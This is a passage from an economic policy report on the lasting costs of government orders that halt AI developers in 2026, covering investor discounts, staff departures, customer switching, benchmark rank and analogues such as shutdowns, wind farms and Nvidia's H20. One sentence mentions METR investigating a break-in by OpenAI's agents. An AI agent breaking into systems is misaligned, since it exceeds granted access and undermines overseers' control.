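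Investors who bought in November knew about both episodes. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus covered risks, by Nolan's count. The company warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, however the litigation ended. It also said the dispute might cause "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard. So the offer price already included whatever discount investors wanted for the risk of future government orders.

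That discount could be large without anyone noticing. If it was 8 per cent, as in the first row of the earlier table, Anthropic would have been worth about $130 billion more at the offer price without it. The company received about $79.4 billion for its new shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Without the discount, the same shares would have raised about $6.9 billion more. A strong share sale shows only that any discount was too small to stop Anthropic raising a great deal of money.

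Lenders have not yet shown how they would react. After the listing, Amodei said he hoped Anthropic would one day have an investment-grade credit rating and could then use debt. Technology companies' private purchases of shares don't show what lenders think, because the ones that supply Anthropic gain when it grows.

### Whether other developers pay too

An order against one developer could raise financing costs for others if investors think the government may use the same power against them. The September ruling gave investors some reason to think so. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and left other contractors less certain of their position. CCIA represents companies that would like the power narrowed, but its reasoning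 applies to any AI company that sells to the Pentagon and wants to limit how the military uses its models.

Rivals may also gain from the order, and the gain can outweigh the extra risk. Suppose an order against one company raises a rival's λ in the formula from 0 to 0.05. If r − g and L are both 5 per cent, the rival's value falls by just under 5 per cent. If the rival also wins enough of the stopped company's customers to raise its cash flow by 5 per cent, its value is unchanged, and a larger increase in cash flow makes it worth more than before. Under an industry-wide order, no company can win customers from a stopped rival, so financing costs should rise for everyone.

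Investors may instead blame the company. If they believe that Anthropic provoked the government, they can avoid the risk by backing a developer that has a better relationship with the government. Mathews (2026) found in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that Anthropic's own backers held opposite views of the dispute at the time.

The largest developers show no sign of a general rise in financing costs. SpaceX, which also makes AI models, raised $85.7 billion when it listed its shares in June, according to Moran, and OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors became more cautious about AI that autumn, but The Korea Times attributes this to heavy spending and mounting debt. The largest developers are also the best able to survive an order, so any increase would probably appear first in the interest that small developers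 pay on loans, and the terms of those loans are usually private.

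## Staff departures during a stoppage

A developer that runs short of money during a stoppage may lay people off. Other employees may leave by choice, because they want to keep working or doubt that the company will recover. Withdrawing the order does not bring either group back, and a company that has lost the people who understood a training run may struggle to resume it even from a perfect checkpoint. Research on other workplaces suggests that a short stoppage usually causes modest staff losses that build up over a year or two, but none of that research covers a company whose rivals were ready to hire its staff the same week.

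### Why departures are hard to undo

A checkpoint contains the state of a training run but not the reasons for the team's decisions. A few engineers may know why the team changed the settings in week five, which data it removed and which warnings it can safely ignore. They may have written some of this down, but notes seldom cover everything a newcomer needs.

The risk is much greater if colleagues leave together. Suppose only three people understand the system that feeds data into a run, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving during an order. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If they would leave only as a team, it is 1 in 20. AI researchers sometimes move in groups, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. Small teams can also break up without a government order. Only three of the 14 people who wrote Meta's 2023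 Llama paper were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

Rivals can immediately hire staff who leave during a stoppage. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most non-compete agreements. An engineer who joins a competitor may not take code or confidential documents, but she takes her skill and judgement. If she resigns on the first day of a thirty-day order, and the company needs four months to find a successor who then needs three months to learn the system, the gap lasts until six months after the order ends.

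### What keeps people in place

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest (become the employee's own) over several years. Someone with $4 million of shares vesting evenly over four years gives up $3 million by leaving after one. A rival can replace the lost shares, but that makes the employee expensive to hire. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most of Anthropic's share awards vest over four years and that, until the November listing, they also depended on the company going public. At the end of June, Anthropic had yet to record about $23.7 billion of these awards as a cost. Staff therefore had a great deal to lose by leaving, although that figure is not the shares' market value.

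An order can weaken this incentive to stay by lowering the share price. If the price halves, the employee in the example gives up only $1.5 million by leaving, and a rival needs to offer only half as much as before to make up for the loss.

An expected share sale gives staff another reason to delay leaving, but only until it happens. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that staff and some other shareholders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day of trading and about 1.6 billion within 76 days. Former employees can sell on the same schedule, so staff do not have to stay at the company while they wait to sell. Anthropic's staff are therefore probably richer, and freer to leave, than they were during the June order.

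The appeal of other employers depends on which companies the order stops. If it stops only one, a researcher there can get back to work on a large cluster by changing jobs. An industry-wide order would impose the same restrictions at every rival it covers, but she could still leave for a university, another industry or a developer in a country where the order does not apply. Such an order could therefore reduce moves between companies while still driving people out of the field.

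### How many people return after a layoff

Most workers return after an ordinary temporary layoff. In *Recall and Unemployment*, Fujita and Moscarini (2017) used a large American household survey covering 1990 to 2013. They followed people who lost a job, stayed in the labour market and later found work, and checked whether they had returned to their old employer. From 1996 onwards, 85 to 87 per cent of workers on temporary layoff had, as had 17 to 24 per cent of those who lost their jobs with no indication that they would return. Some of these returns are estimates, because the survey lost track of certain employers during long spells without work.

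The figures are encouraging for a small developer that has to lay people off for a month, but they probably overstate how many it would get back. They leave out anyone who went straight to a new job, as a sought-after AI engineer probably would. Fujita and Moscarini also found that returning was most common among older workers, union members and people in goods-producing industries. A fast-growing developer has many recent recruits, who were less likely to return. About 64 per cent of unemployed workers with at least three years in the job returned, compared with 34 to 44 per cent of those with less than a year.

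In the survey, a layoff counted as temporary if the worker had a return date or expected to be back within six months. An employer under an order with no end date can't honestly promise either. *Temporary Layoffs, Loss-of-Recall*, by Gertler, Huckfeldt and Trigari, studies how layoffs that everyone expected to be temporary become permanent when workers lose touch with their old employer. A firm expiry date on the order would help a company stay in touch with its workers. The gap between 85 and 20 per cent exaggerates the benefit of a date, though, since employers tend to give dates for jobs they expect to survive.

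### Staff losses after government shutdowns

A developer with money would keep paying its staff during a stoppage, so layoffs are an imperfect comparison. American government shutdowns are closer. When Congress fails to fund agencies, they send many employees home on unpaid furlough, but Congress has always paid them afterwards.

Herpfer, Maturana and Teodorescu (2024), in *Human Capital, Intrinsic Motivation, and Productivity*, studied the sixteen-day shutdown of October 2013 using the records of more than 347,000 employees at 115 bureaus. Because the government could not tell them which individuals had been furloughed, they compared bureaus that furloughed at least half their staff with the other bureaus, before and after the shutdown. Employees of the mostly furloughed bureaus became 1.48 percentage points more likely to leave within a year, a 31 per cent increase on the average rate.

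American University's *Employee Turnover Effects of the 2018–2019 United States Federal Government Shutdown* (2025) summarizes a second study, which applied a similar method to a shutdown more than twice as long.

| | 16 days in 2013 | 35 days in 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in all departures | 31% | 19% |
| Increase in resignations | 31% | 17% |
| Effect of furloughing more staff | More departures | No simple pattern |

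The longer shutdown had a smaller percentage effect on departures, so length alone does not explain how many people leave. The comparison is loose because the methods differ and the pandemic disrupted the job market soon after the later shutdown. Herpfer and colleagues chose to study the earlier shutdown partly to avoid that disruption.

More than half of the extra departures in 2013 were retirements, which would matter little at a young AI company. But resignations rose by the same percentage, and younger employees with better prospects elsewhere were the most likely to resign. Inventors with patents are the group most like AI researchers. Within four years of the shutdown, 6.1 per cent of these inventors at mostly furloughed agencies had resigned, compared with 3.0 per cent at other agencies. The study could match only 384 inventors to employment records, so this difference is suggestive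 at best.

The staff losses grew for about two years, and the bureaus did not refill the posts. In the study's raw averages, the extra share of staff who had left was about 1.6 percentage points after two years and 1.2 points after four, so some people had only left sooner than they would have anyway, but most of the loss remained. Employees received back pay, so Herpfer, Maturana and Teodorescu (2025), writing about the same research, attribute the departures to lower morale. They estimate that offsetting this would have taken a pay rise of roughly 10 per cent. A rich AI developer could offer such a rise much more easily than a government agency could.

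Shutdowns also interrupt recruitment. In January 2019 the closed agencies hired at half the rate of unaffected ones, according to LinkedIn data in the Partnership for Public Service's *Longest Federal Government Shutdown in History* (2019). A growing company might be hurt more by the missed hires than by the departures.

These results are hard to convert into a forecast for an AI developer because AI staff change jobs much more often than civil servants. TechRepublic reports figures published in 2025 by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which show that 80 per cent of recruits at Anthropic and 67 per cent at OpenAI were still there two years after joining. That works out at about 11 and 18 per cent leaving each year. A company of 1,000 people that normally loses 11 per cent a year would lose about 15 more people if a stoppage added 1.48 percentage points, as in 2013, or about 34 more if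 it raised the normal rate by 31 per cent. An order against a single firm could cause more departures than either estimate, because rival companies could recruit its staff, while no competing government was trying to hire the furloughed civil servants.

### The loss of a key scientist

These counts give every employee equal weight, but some matter far more to a project than others. *Superstar Extinction*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, examined the collaborators of 112 leading scientists who died. The collaborators' published output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover. Deaths are a cleaner test than resignations, because a scientist may resign from a project that is already failing.

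If the output of a twenty-person team at an AI laboratory fell 6 per cent after its leader left, the team would lose 1.2 people's work on top of the leader's own. The loss might be smaller in a company, where the leader's code stays behind and managers can assign someone else to the problem. But a researcher who changes employer may help a competitor, unlike one who dies. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the damage depended more on whether people worked on similar ideas than on whether they worked in the same place, so a laboratory could expect most of the harm to fall on the leader's own line of research.

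### OpenAI's five days without Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had offered to employ all of them. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and the mass departure did not happen.

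The episode supports the idea that a quick reversal can prevent lasting damage. It also shows that almost an entire workforce can prepare to leave over a weekend if another company offers it both jobs and computing. If the board had held out for a month, restoring Altman might have come too late.

But OpenAI's staff had more influence over their board than they would have over a government. Their threat to leave endangered the company the directors controlled, while the same threat under an emergency order might not trouble the officials who issued it. Unlike staff during a stoppage, the employees could still do their work. They also had a financial reason to want the old management back, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion.

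Some important people left later. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted against Altman and then regretted it. He resigned in May 2024 and founded a rival laboratory. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned that September, as did two research leaders. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) notes that Sutskever did not publicly blame a particular safety dispute, and that the three September departures were presented as separate decisions. Nobody can say how many of the four would have stayed without the crisis.

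### Departures in 2026

A limited search of news coverage found no departure from OpenAI or Anthropic that anyone attributed to the stoppages of 2026. This is weak evidence that the stoppages caused none. People seldom give their full reasons for leaving, and if AI staff behave like the civil servants of 2013, many departures would come a year or more later.

The June order unsettled Anthropic's employees. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* relays a New York Times account in which managers' explanations changed several times and staff still did not understand the order almost a week later. The account quotes one employee asking, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?" but mentions no resignations.

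OpenAI lost many senior people that year for reasons other than its pauses. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) lists departures and changes of role connected with illness, a reorganisation and a wish to work on AI safety from outside a leading laboratory.

A few of these cases suggest how researchers react when they can't do their work. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left in January after the company repeatedly refused his requests for more computing power, according to people close to him cited in The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*. In April the head of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, left a few weeks after the company closed it. The head of its science group left as the company merged the group into other teams, The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid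 enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026) reports. None of them could expect the old arrangement to return, so a researcher whose run will restart in thirty days has more reason to stay than they did.

Staff can also lose their jobs because of the incident that led to a pause. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on confidential information, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. One of them said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. Either way, the company might have lost the same three people even if it had never paused training.

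### When a stoppage helps to keep staff

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Employees who want development to slow down might be more willing to stay at a company that stops when it finds a danger, and might leave one that carries on.

The letter is better evidence of attitudes than of what people would do. Its signatories chose to sign, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. People who ask for the means to slow an industry down may also not welcome a sudden order against their own employer. Herpfer and colleagues suggest that furloughs may especially disillusion workers with altruistic motives if they feel unfairly treated. Such people might be more likely to keep supporting an order if the government published its evidence and applied the order to every developer than if it targeted one company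 without explanation.

A company can also give people other work. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which shows that a large developer can reassign many people, though a training pause might idle different staff. Furloughed civil servants did not have this option, because the law forbade them even to volunteer. If an order stops only a training run, researchers can still study the unfinished model, improve its tests or plan the next run, as long as they have access to the files and a few chips. If officials seal off the whole cluster, much of that work stops too.

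Moving staff to other work during a stoppage has limits. A researcher who joined to train new models may accept a month of security work but not a year, and a small company may not have enough useful work to offer.

### Orders that bar people from their own work

The June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the two models. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that customers could face the same problem if their foreign employees use a restricted model.

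An order that restricted foreign employees' access to a company's models could drive them away even if it never stopped the company's work. A foreign engineer would be unable to work on the models while her American colleagues continued, and she could return to similar work by joining a rival that the order did not cover. If the government restricted every developer's models in this way, she might have to leave the country to continue in her field, and both the company and the United States would lose her.

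Visa rules make layoffs harder to reverse for some of these employees. The H-1B visa ties a skilled foreign worker to a sponsoring employer. If the job ends, she generally has up to sixty days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, so she cannot wait out a ninety-day order. The company also may not put her on unpaid leave for lack of work. Newsweek counted 219 H-1B approvals for Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*, but that total does not show how many current employees hold the visa.

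Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that the government might take "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". The company reported no such action, but an employee who takes the warning seriously would still have a reason to leave after the government lifted an export order.

Officials could avoid much of this harm by exempting existing employees from the start, instead of two weeks later, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5. An immediate exemption would have been harder to justify if officials had suspected that an employee might leak the model, but a ban based on nationality would not have covered an American employee who planned to leak it.

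## Customers and competitive position lost during a stoppage

Customers, like employees, can leave for a rival during a stoppage, and rivals keep improving their models in the meantime. Based on recent trends, an eighteen-day halt in research would set a leading developer back too little to measure, while a ninety-day halt could drop it out of the leading group. Some customers who leave will not come back, and how many leave depends partly on how long they expect the order to last.

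### How far a stopped developer falls behind

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than fifty standard tests into one score for each AI model. GPT-4 scored about 126 when it came out in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In another analysis, it found a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024.

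If a developer normally improves by r points a year and an order stops its research for d days, it falls behind by r × d/365 points. The last column compares the length of the halt with the seven weeks that a typical leading model has stayed on top.

| Research halted for | Loss at 14 points a year | Loss at 15 points a year | Length of halt ÷ seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 0.7 points | 0.7 points | 0.4 |
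| 30 days | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | 0.6 |
| 90 days | 3.5 points | 3.7 points | 1.8 |

A loss of 0.7 points is about as large as the gap between the two best models in June 2026. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, Anthropic's first lead in more than a year. Epoch AI later put the gap at 0.8 points, but another of its tables has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so it is unclear which model is better, and the effect of an eighteen-day halt would be unclear too.

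A ninety-day stoppage would matter more. Since September 2024, a new model has taken the top place twelve times, and only one of them beat the previous leader by more than 3.7 points. The median margin was about 2.2 points. If Fable 5 had scored 3.7 points lower, it would have tied with the standard version of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had been selling since April, and its lead over Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in the table, would have been only 1.5 points instead of about 5.

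GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that no later model had come close. By Epoch AI's count, the 17 leaders after GPT-4 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. If officials stopped a developer's research for ninety days when it was about to take the lead, a rival might therefore pass its new model's score before the research resumed. The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates how quickly positions change, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error.

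An order that stops service prevents a company from selling its model while it is the best available. Fable 5 was still in first place 84 days after its release, according to Epoch's September figures, and the public had been unable to use it for about a fifth of that time. If it had led for only seven weeks, the order would have blocked public use for more than a third of its time in first place.

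A leading developer's lead over free alternatives is harder to express. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. The two averages don't match, because at 15 points a year an 8-point gap would take more than six months to close. A ninety-day halt is about three-quarters of the lag measured in time but less than half of it measured in points. On either measure the developer would stay ahead of the open models, but it would have much less to justify its prices.

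### What the estimate assumes

The calculation assumes that research stops completely, that the company never makes up the lost time and that it would otherwise have kept pace with the leaders. A fuller version is

lasting gap = r × (d/365) × s × (1 − c),

where s is the share of research that stops and c is the share of the lost progress that the company later recovers. If half the research continues during a ninety-day order and the company recovers half of what it lost, the gap falls from 3.7 points to 0.9. Researchers who can still plan experiments and study existing models could plausibly achieve that.

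The gap could also be larger than the simple estimate. If a thirty-day order causes a company to lose its computing capacity or the engineers who understood a training run, and the company needs another sixty days to replace them, it loses ninety days of progress.

The index is an imperfect measure. Epoch AI warns that scores shift as new results arrive and that developers may publish only their more flattering results. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute changed the statistical method behind the index on 4 November. Two weeks later it reported a trial of six models on its own office work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A customer who cares about one kind of work may not notice a three-point difference, or may find that the lower-scoring model works better.

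### Stopping one developer or all of them

On competitive position alone, an order that halts every developer is much easier to reverse than one that halts a single developer. Rivals gain up to 3.7 points on a developer whose research alone is halted for ninety days, but the gaps between developers need not change if all of them stop. A stopped company's customers also cannot move to a competitor that is offline too.

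But the same order can affect companies differently depending on where they are in their schedules. Suppose one developer finished training its new model yesterday and another needs ten more days. Without an order, the first would have the market to itself for ten days. A ninety-day ban on training for both would extend that to a hundred days. Officials could reduce this effect by letting nearly complete runs finish, but only if those runs were not the ones that worried them.

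An American order would also leave foreign developers free to continue. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a ninety-day American halt would cut that lead by about three months. The lead might shrink by less if Chinese progress depends partly on copying recent American work.

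An industry-wide halt to service would do far more harm to the public than an order against one company, because hospitals, software companies and everyone else who relies on AI would lose their main supplier and their alternatives at the same time. Some could run open models on their own machines, which an order to the developers would not reach. Stopping every company because of a flaw in one model also increases L and so raises the threshold L/D, which means officials would need stronger evidence of danger. An order against one company spares most users but gives that company's rivals time to take its place. For a defect in a single model, the narrower order will usually be the right one, but officials should expect some of the damage to the company to last.

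### Why customers leave and why they may not return

A customer that changes AI supplier has to rewrite its instructions for the new model, connect the model to its internal software, test the results and get approval from its security staff. At first this work protects a stopped company, because many customers would rather wait than switch. Customers that do switch would face similar work to return, which makes them more likely to stay with the rival.

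Suppose a customer loses $5,000 for each day without a model, and moving to another supplier costs $100,000. The customer should wait if it expects the stoppage to last less than twenty days and move at once if it expects longer. Suppose it expects thirty days and moves. When the order ends, moving back would cost another $60,000 and bring only $2,000 a month in better service or lower prices. The customer would need thirty months to recover the expense, so it stays with the new supplier.

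The customer decides whether to leave based on how long it expects the order to last, because it can't know the actual length. It waits if officials announce on the first day that the order will expire after eighteen days, but if they give no date and it guesses thirty, it leaves, even if the order also ends after eighteen.

Customers can leave more easily when a close substitute is available. In mid-November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead another combined index, run by Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Within days OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the new Astra more than doubles Fable 5.2's pass rate on a test of legal work, at about one-sixth of the cost, and that it cuts the previous Astra's main prices by 20 per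 cent. OpenAI chose those comparisons, but a law firm that had just lost access to Claude would have had good reason to try the new model.

Long contracts can delay the loss of customers. A customer that pays for each request can leave the same day, while one with a yearly contract may wait for the company to restore service and then decline to renew. The company's revenue would then look healthy when the order ended but fall months later. After the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, some of its customers shortened or reduced their contracts, which can also reduce later revenue.

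Surveys from before the stoppages of 2026 suggest that businesses seldom changed supplier but often used several. Menlo Ventures found in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that only 11 per cent of the companies it surveyed had switched supplier in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and nothing had forced those customers to look elsewhere. In a survey of 100 executives that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published the same year, 37 per cent used five or more models.

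A customer with several suppliers can redirect its work within hours, so the stopped company loses that revenue almost immediately. The customer can switch back just as easily when the order ends. Companies whose customers already use several models may therefore lose more revenue during an order but recover more of it afterwards.

Customers that had one supplier and now want two are the most likely to cause a small, permanent loss. Suppose a bank spent $100,000 a month with a developer before an order. Afterwards the bank returns but keeps 30 per cent of its work with a rival in case of another stoppage. The developer loses $30,000 a month, although a count of its customers would show a complete recovery.

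The rival's customers may also want a second supplier. In a market of two equal developers, if every customer moved 30 per cent of its work to the other developer, neither would lose revenue overall. But after an order against one company, that company's customers have the most reason to spread their risk, and other buyers have some reason not to choose it as their backup.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

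At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, citing privacy failings and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and refunded subscribers. It restored the service about four weeks later, on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to object to the use of their data in training.

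OpenAI did not publish its Italian user numbers, so the best evidence is how users behaved. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did use of Tor, software that can hide a user's location.

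The recovery came while ChatGPT was still officially unavailable, so many of these people had probably found a way back to it, switched to another tool or returned to working without one. OpenAI would lose nothing lasting from those who found a way back, but might from those who switched. In a later paper covering more than 36,000 programmers, the same two economists found a less uniform effect. Experienced programmers did worse on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Neither paper measured how many customers OpenAI kept.

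ChatGPT's worldwide traffic kept growing, from about 1.6 billion visits in March to about 1.8 billion in April, according to estimates by the web-analytics firm Similarweb. Italy's share of that traffic was too small for a lasting loss there to show up in the totals, but the growth rules out serious damage to the company as a whole.

Conditions in 2023 also favoured OpenAI. GPT-4, which paying ChatGPT users could choose, had reached the top of Epoch's index two weeks before the stoppage and stayed there for a year. Google had not yet released its chatbot in Italy, and the main alternative, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, ran on OpenAI's technology. A developer that lost a large market for four weeks in 2026 would face several rivals with models about as good as its own.

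### South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek downloads

The Chinese developer DeepSeek withdrew its chatbot from South Korean app stores on 15 February 2025, on the advice of the country's privacy regulator, which was investigating how the company handled personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed ten weeks later, on 28 April, with a revised privacy policy.

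New installations of DeepSeek were already falling before the suspension. The research firm WiseApp estimated that it had 1.21 million weekly users in South Korea in late January, second to ChatGPT, which had 4.93 million. Another tracking service, Mobile Index, recorded about 171,000 new installations on 28 January and about 34,000 two days later, a fall of 80 per cent. Early in February several ministries also blocked DeepSeek on their computers.

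An analyst who compared January with May would therefore blame the suspension for a decline that had mostly begun without it. Curiosity about a new app was fading, and users had heard privacy warnings from officials and the press. The suspension could still have stopped a recovery, because DeepSeek could not replace departing users while nobody could download the app. The January and February figures don't show how much of that loss remained after April. They do show how much timing matters, because a suspension that began on 28 January would have lost DeepSeek far more new users in its first two days than it lost in two days of mid-February.

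### The stop on Nvidia's H20 sales to China

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed for China to comply with earlier American export limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, with no end date. In July the government assured the company that it would grant licences, and it began to do so in August. In return, Nvidia was to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's accounts record what happened to sales:

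| Quarter ending | H20 sales to China | Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion, before the restriction | $44.1 billion |
| 27 July 2025 | None | $46.7 billion |
| 26 October 2025 | Negligible (about $50 million of H20s in all) | $57.0 billion |

Nvidia told investors in August that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the October quarter if political obstacles eased. Actual sales were about $50 million. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

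The American order directly caused the sales Nvidia lost between April and July. The company could not ship $2.5 billion of chips in the April quarter and estimated the next quarter's lost sales at about $8 billion. It also took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. The sales figures may somewhat overstate normal demand, because Chinese companies had reason to stockpile if they expected a ban.

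After August, the main obstacle to H20 sales in China was the Chinese government. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. So withdrawing the American restriction could not restore the market.

It is debatable how much of this later loss the American order caused. China had promoted its own chips for years, and in September 2025 the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Financial Times. That suggests the policy was more than a reaction to the H20 ban. But the ban showed Chinese buyers once again that Washington could cut off their supply overnight, and it gave rivals such as Huawei four months with less competition. The Financial Times also reported that Chinese officials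 took offence when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip. The order probably sped up a loss that Nvidia might have suffered anyway.

Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a lasting loss of sales after a legally reversible restriction. It applies only partly to AI developers, because chip buyers commit to hardware and software for years, while many users of an AI model can switch suppliers in a day. But a foreign government could respond to an American order against a developer in much the same way, by telling its own agencies and companies to buy elsewhere.

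### Whether fast growth repairs the damage

Fast growth can make a loss of customers proportionally smaller or leave it the same, depending on where new customers come from. Suppose a developer loses 100 of its 1,000 customers because of an order. If it then gains 2,000 new ones regardless of its size, it ends the year with 2,900 instead of 3,000, a shortfall of 3.3 per cent. But if existing customers recruit new ones, or their payments fund the next model, growth may depend on the company's size. If its remaining 900 customers triple, it has 2,700 instead of 3,000 and is still 10 per cent short.

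Both patterns probably occur in AI. A business that starts using AI next year may not know or care that a developer was offline for eighteen days this year. But a developer with less revenue can buy less computing capacity, which may make its next model worse. Growth can also hide losses that have not been recovered, as may have happened at Anthropic after June 2026. Nvidia's total revenue rose by 29 per cent between the April and October quarters of 2025 while its H20 business in China almost disappeared.

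Growth is more likely to help a developer if the order is short, because a company with more demand than it can serve will soon replace the customers who left, and eighteen days of research is too little to change its rank. But over ninety days, growth is more likely to make things worse, because customers making their first large purchase will choose among the developers that are still open, and a rival may have released a better model by the time the order ends. Even a short order can do a lot of damage if it comes just after a launch, as the June order did, because that is when a new model attracts the most attention and has the fewest comparable rivals.

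## Temporary stoppages in other industries

The stoppages of 2026 are too recent to show what damage remains after several years, but governments have also stopped work in older industries, in some cases long enough ago for the results to be clear. Most of the large projects affected in those industries survived, sometimes because a court or a foreign government stepped in within weeks. Smaller firms often fared worse, as did organisations that depended on the government for income.

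| Stoppage | Official term | Planned length | Actual length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire Wind, April 2025 | Stop-work order | No end date | 33 days | Talks |
| Revolution Wind, August 2025 | Stop-work order | No end date | 31 days | Injunction |
| Five offshore wind farms, December 2025 | Pause | 90 days | 21 to 42 days | Injunctions |
| Deepwater drilling, May 2010 | Suspension, or moratorium | Six months | Four and a half months | The government lifted it early |
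| US foreign aid, January 2025 | Pause | 90 days | Permanent for most programmes | Mass cancellations |
| ZTE, April 2018 | Denial order | Seven years | About three months | Settlement |
| Drug trials | Clinical hold | Until the regulator is satisfied | Days to years | The regulator lifts it or the company gives up |

### Wind farms racing a deadline

On 16 April 2025 the US Interior Department ordered the Norwegian energy company Equinor to stop building Empire Wind, off New York. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum cited a government report that said officials had rushed the project's approval, but he never released the report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration allows New York offshore wind project to restart construction*. Fortune (2025) reported that Equinor was spending up to $50 million a week and had 11 vessels on standby. On 9 May the company warned that it would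 abandon the project within days, at an expected cost of up to $2.7 billion.

The government lifted the order on 19 May. Equinor (2025) thanked Norway's finance minister, who had raised the matter with the US administration, and the country's prime minister. Based on Equinor's weekly cost figure, the 33-day stoppage cost at most about $235 million, less than a tenth of the cost of cancelling the project. The company still aimed to use that year's installation season and start selling power in 2027, according to JPT, an oil industry journal. A developer without a government's support might have had to abandon its project before the order was lifted.

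In August the department stopped Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, citing unspecified national security concerns. The Danish company Ørsted and its partner had finished about 80 per cent of the project. They claimed to be losing $2.3 million a day, or about $71 million over 31 days, which is little more than 1 per cent of the project's $6.2 billion price. The greater danger was a missed deadline. Judge Royce Lamberth, who let work resume on 22 September, said the specialised ship they needed would be unavailable from the end of December until at least 2028, according to CBS News. He also warned that further delay could let Rhode Island and Connecticut end their contracts to buy the power, News From The States reports.

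The loss from such a stoppage grows slowly until the deadline and then jumps. If missing the deadline had destroyed the whole project, the one extra day of stoppage that caused the miss would have cost as much as keeping the ships idle for seven years.

The deadline proved more flexible than it had seemed in court. In January 2026 the installation ship, the Scylla, still had seven turbines to install, and the trade publication Riviera reported that it could leave on 22 February. Crews installed the last turbine in September, according to *Third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational* (Gallucci, 2026). But the injunction had let them work through the autumn, so the outcome does not show what a longer stoppage would have done.

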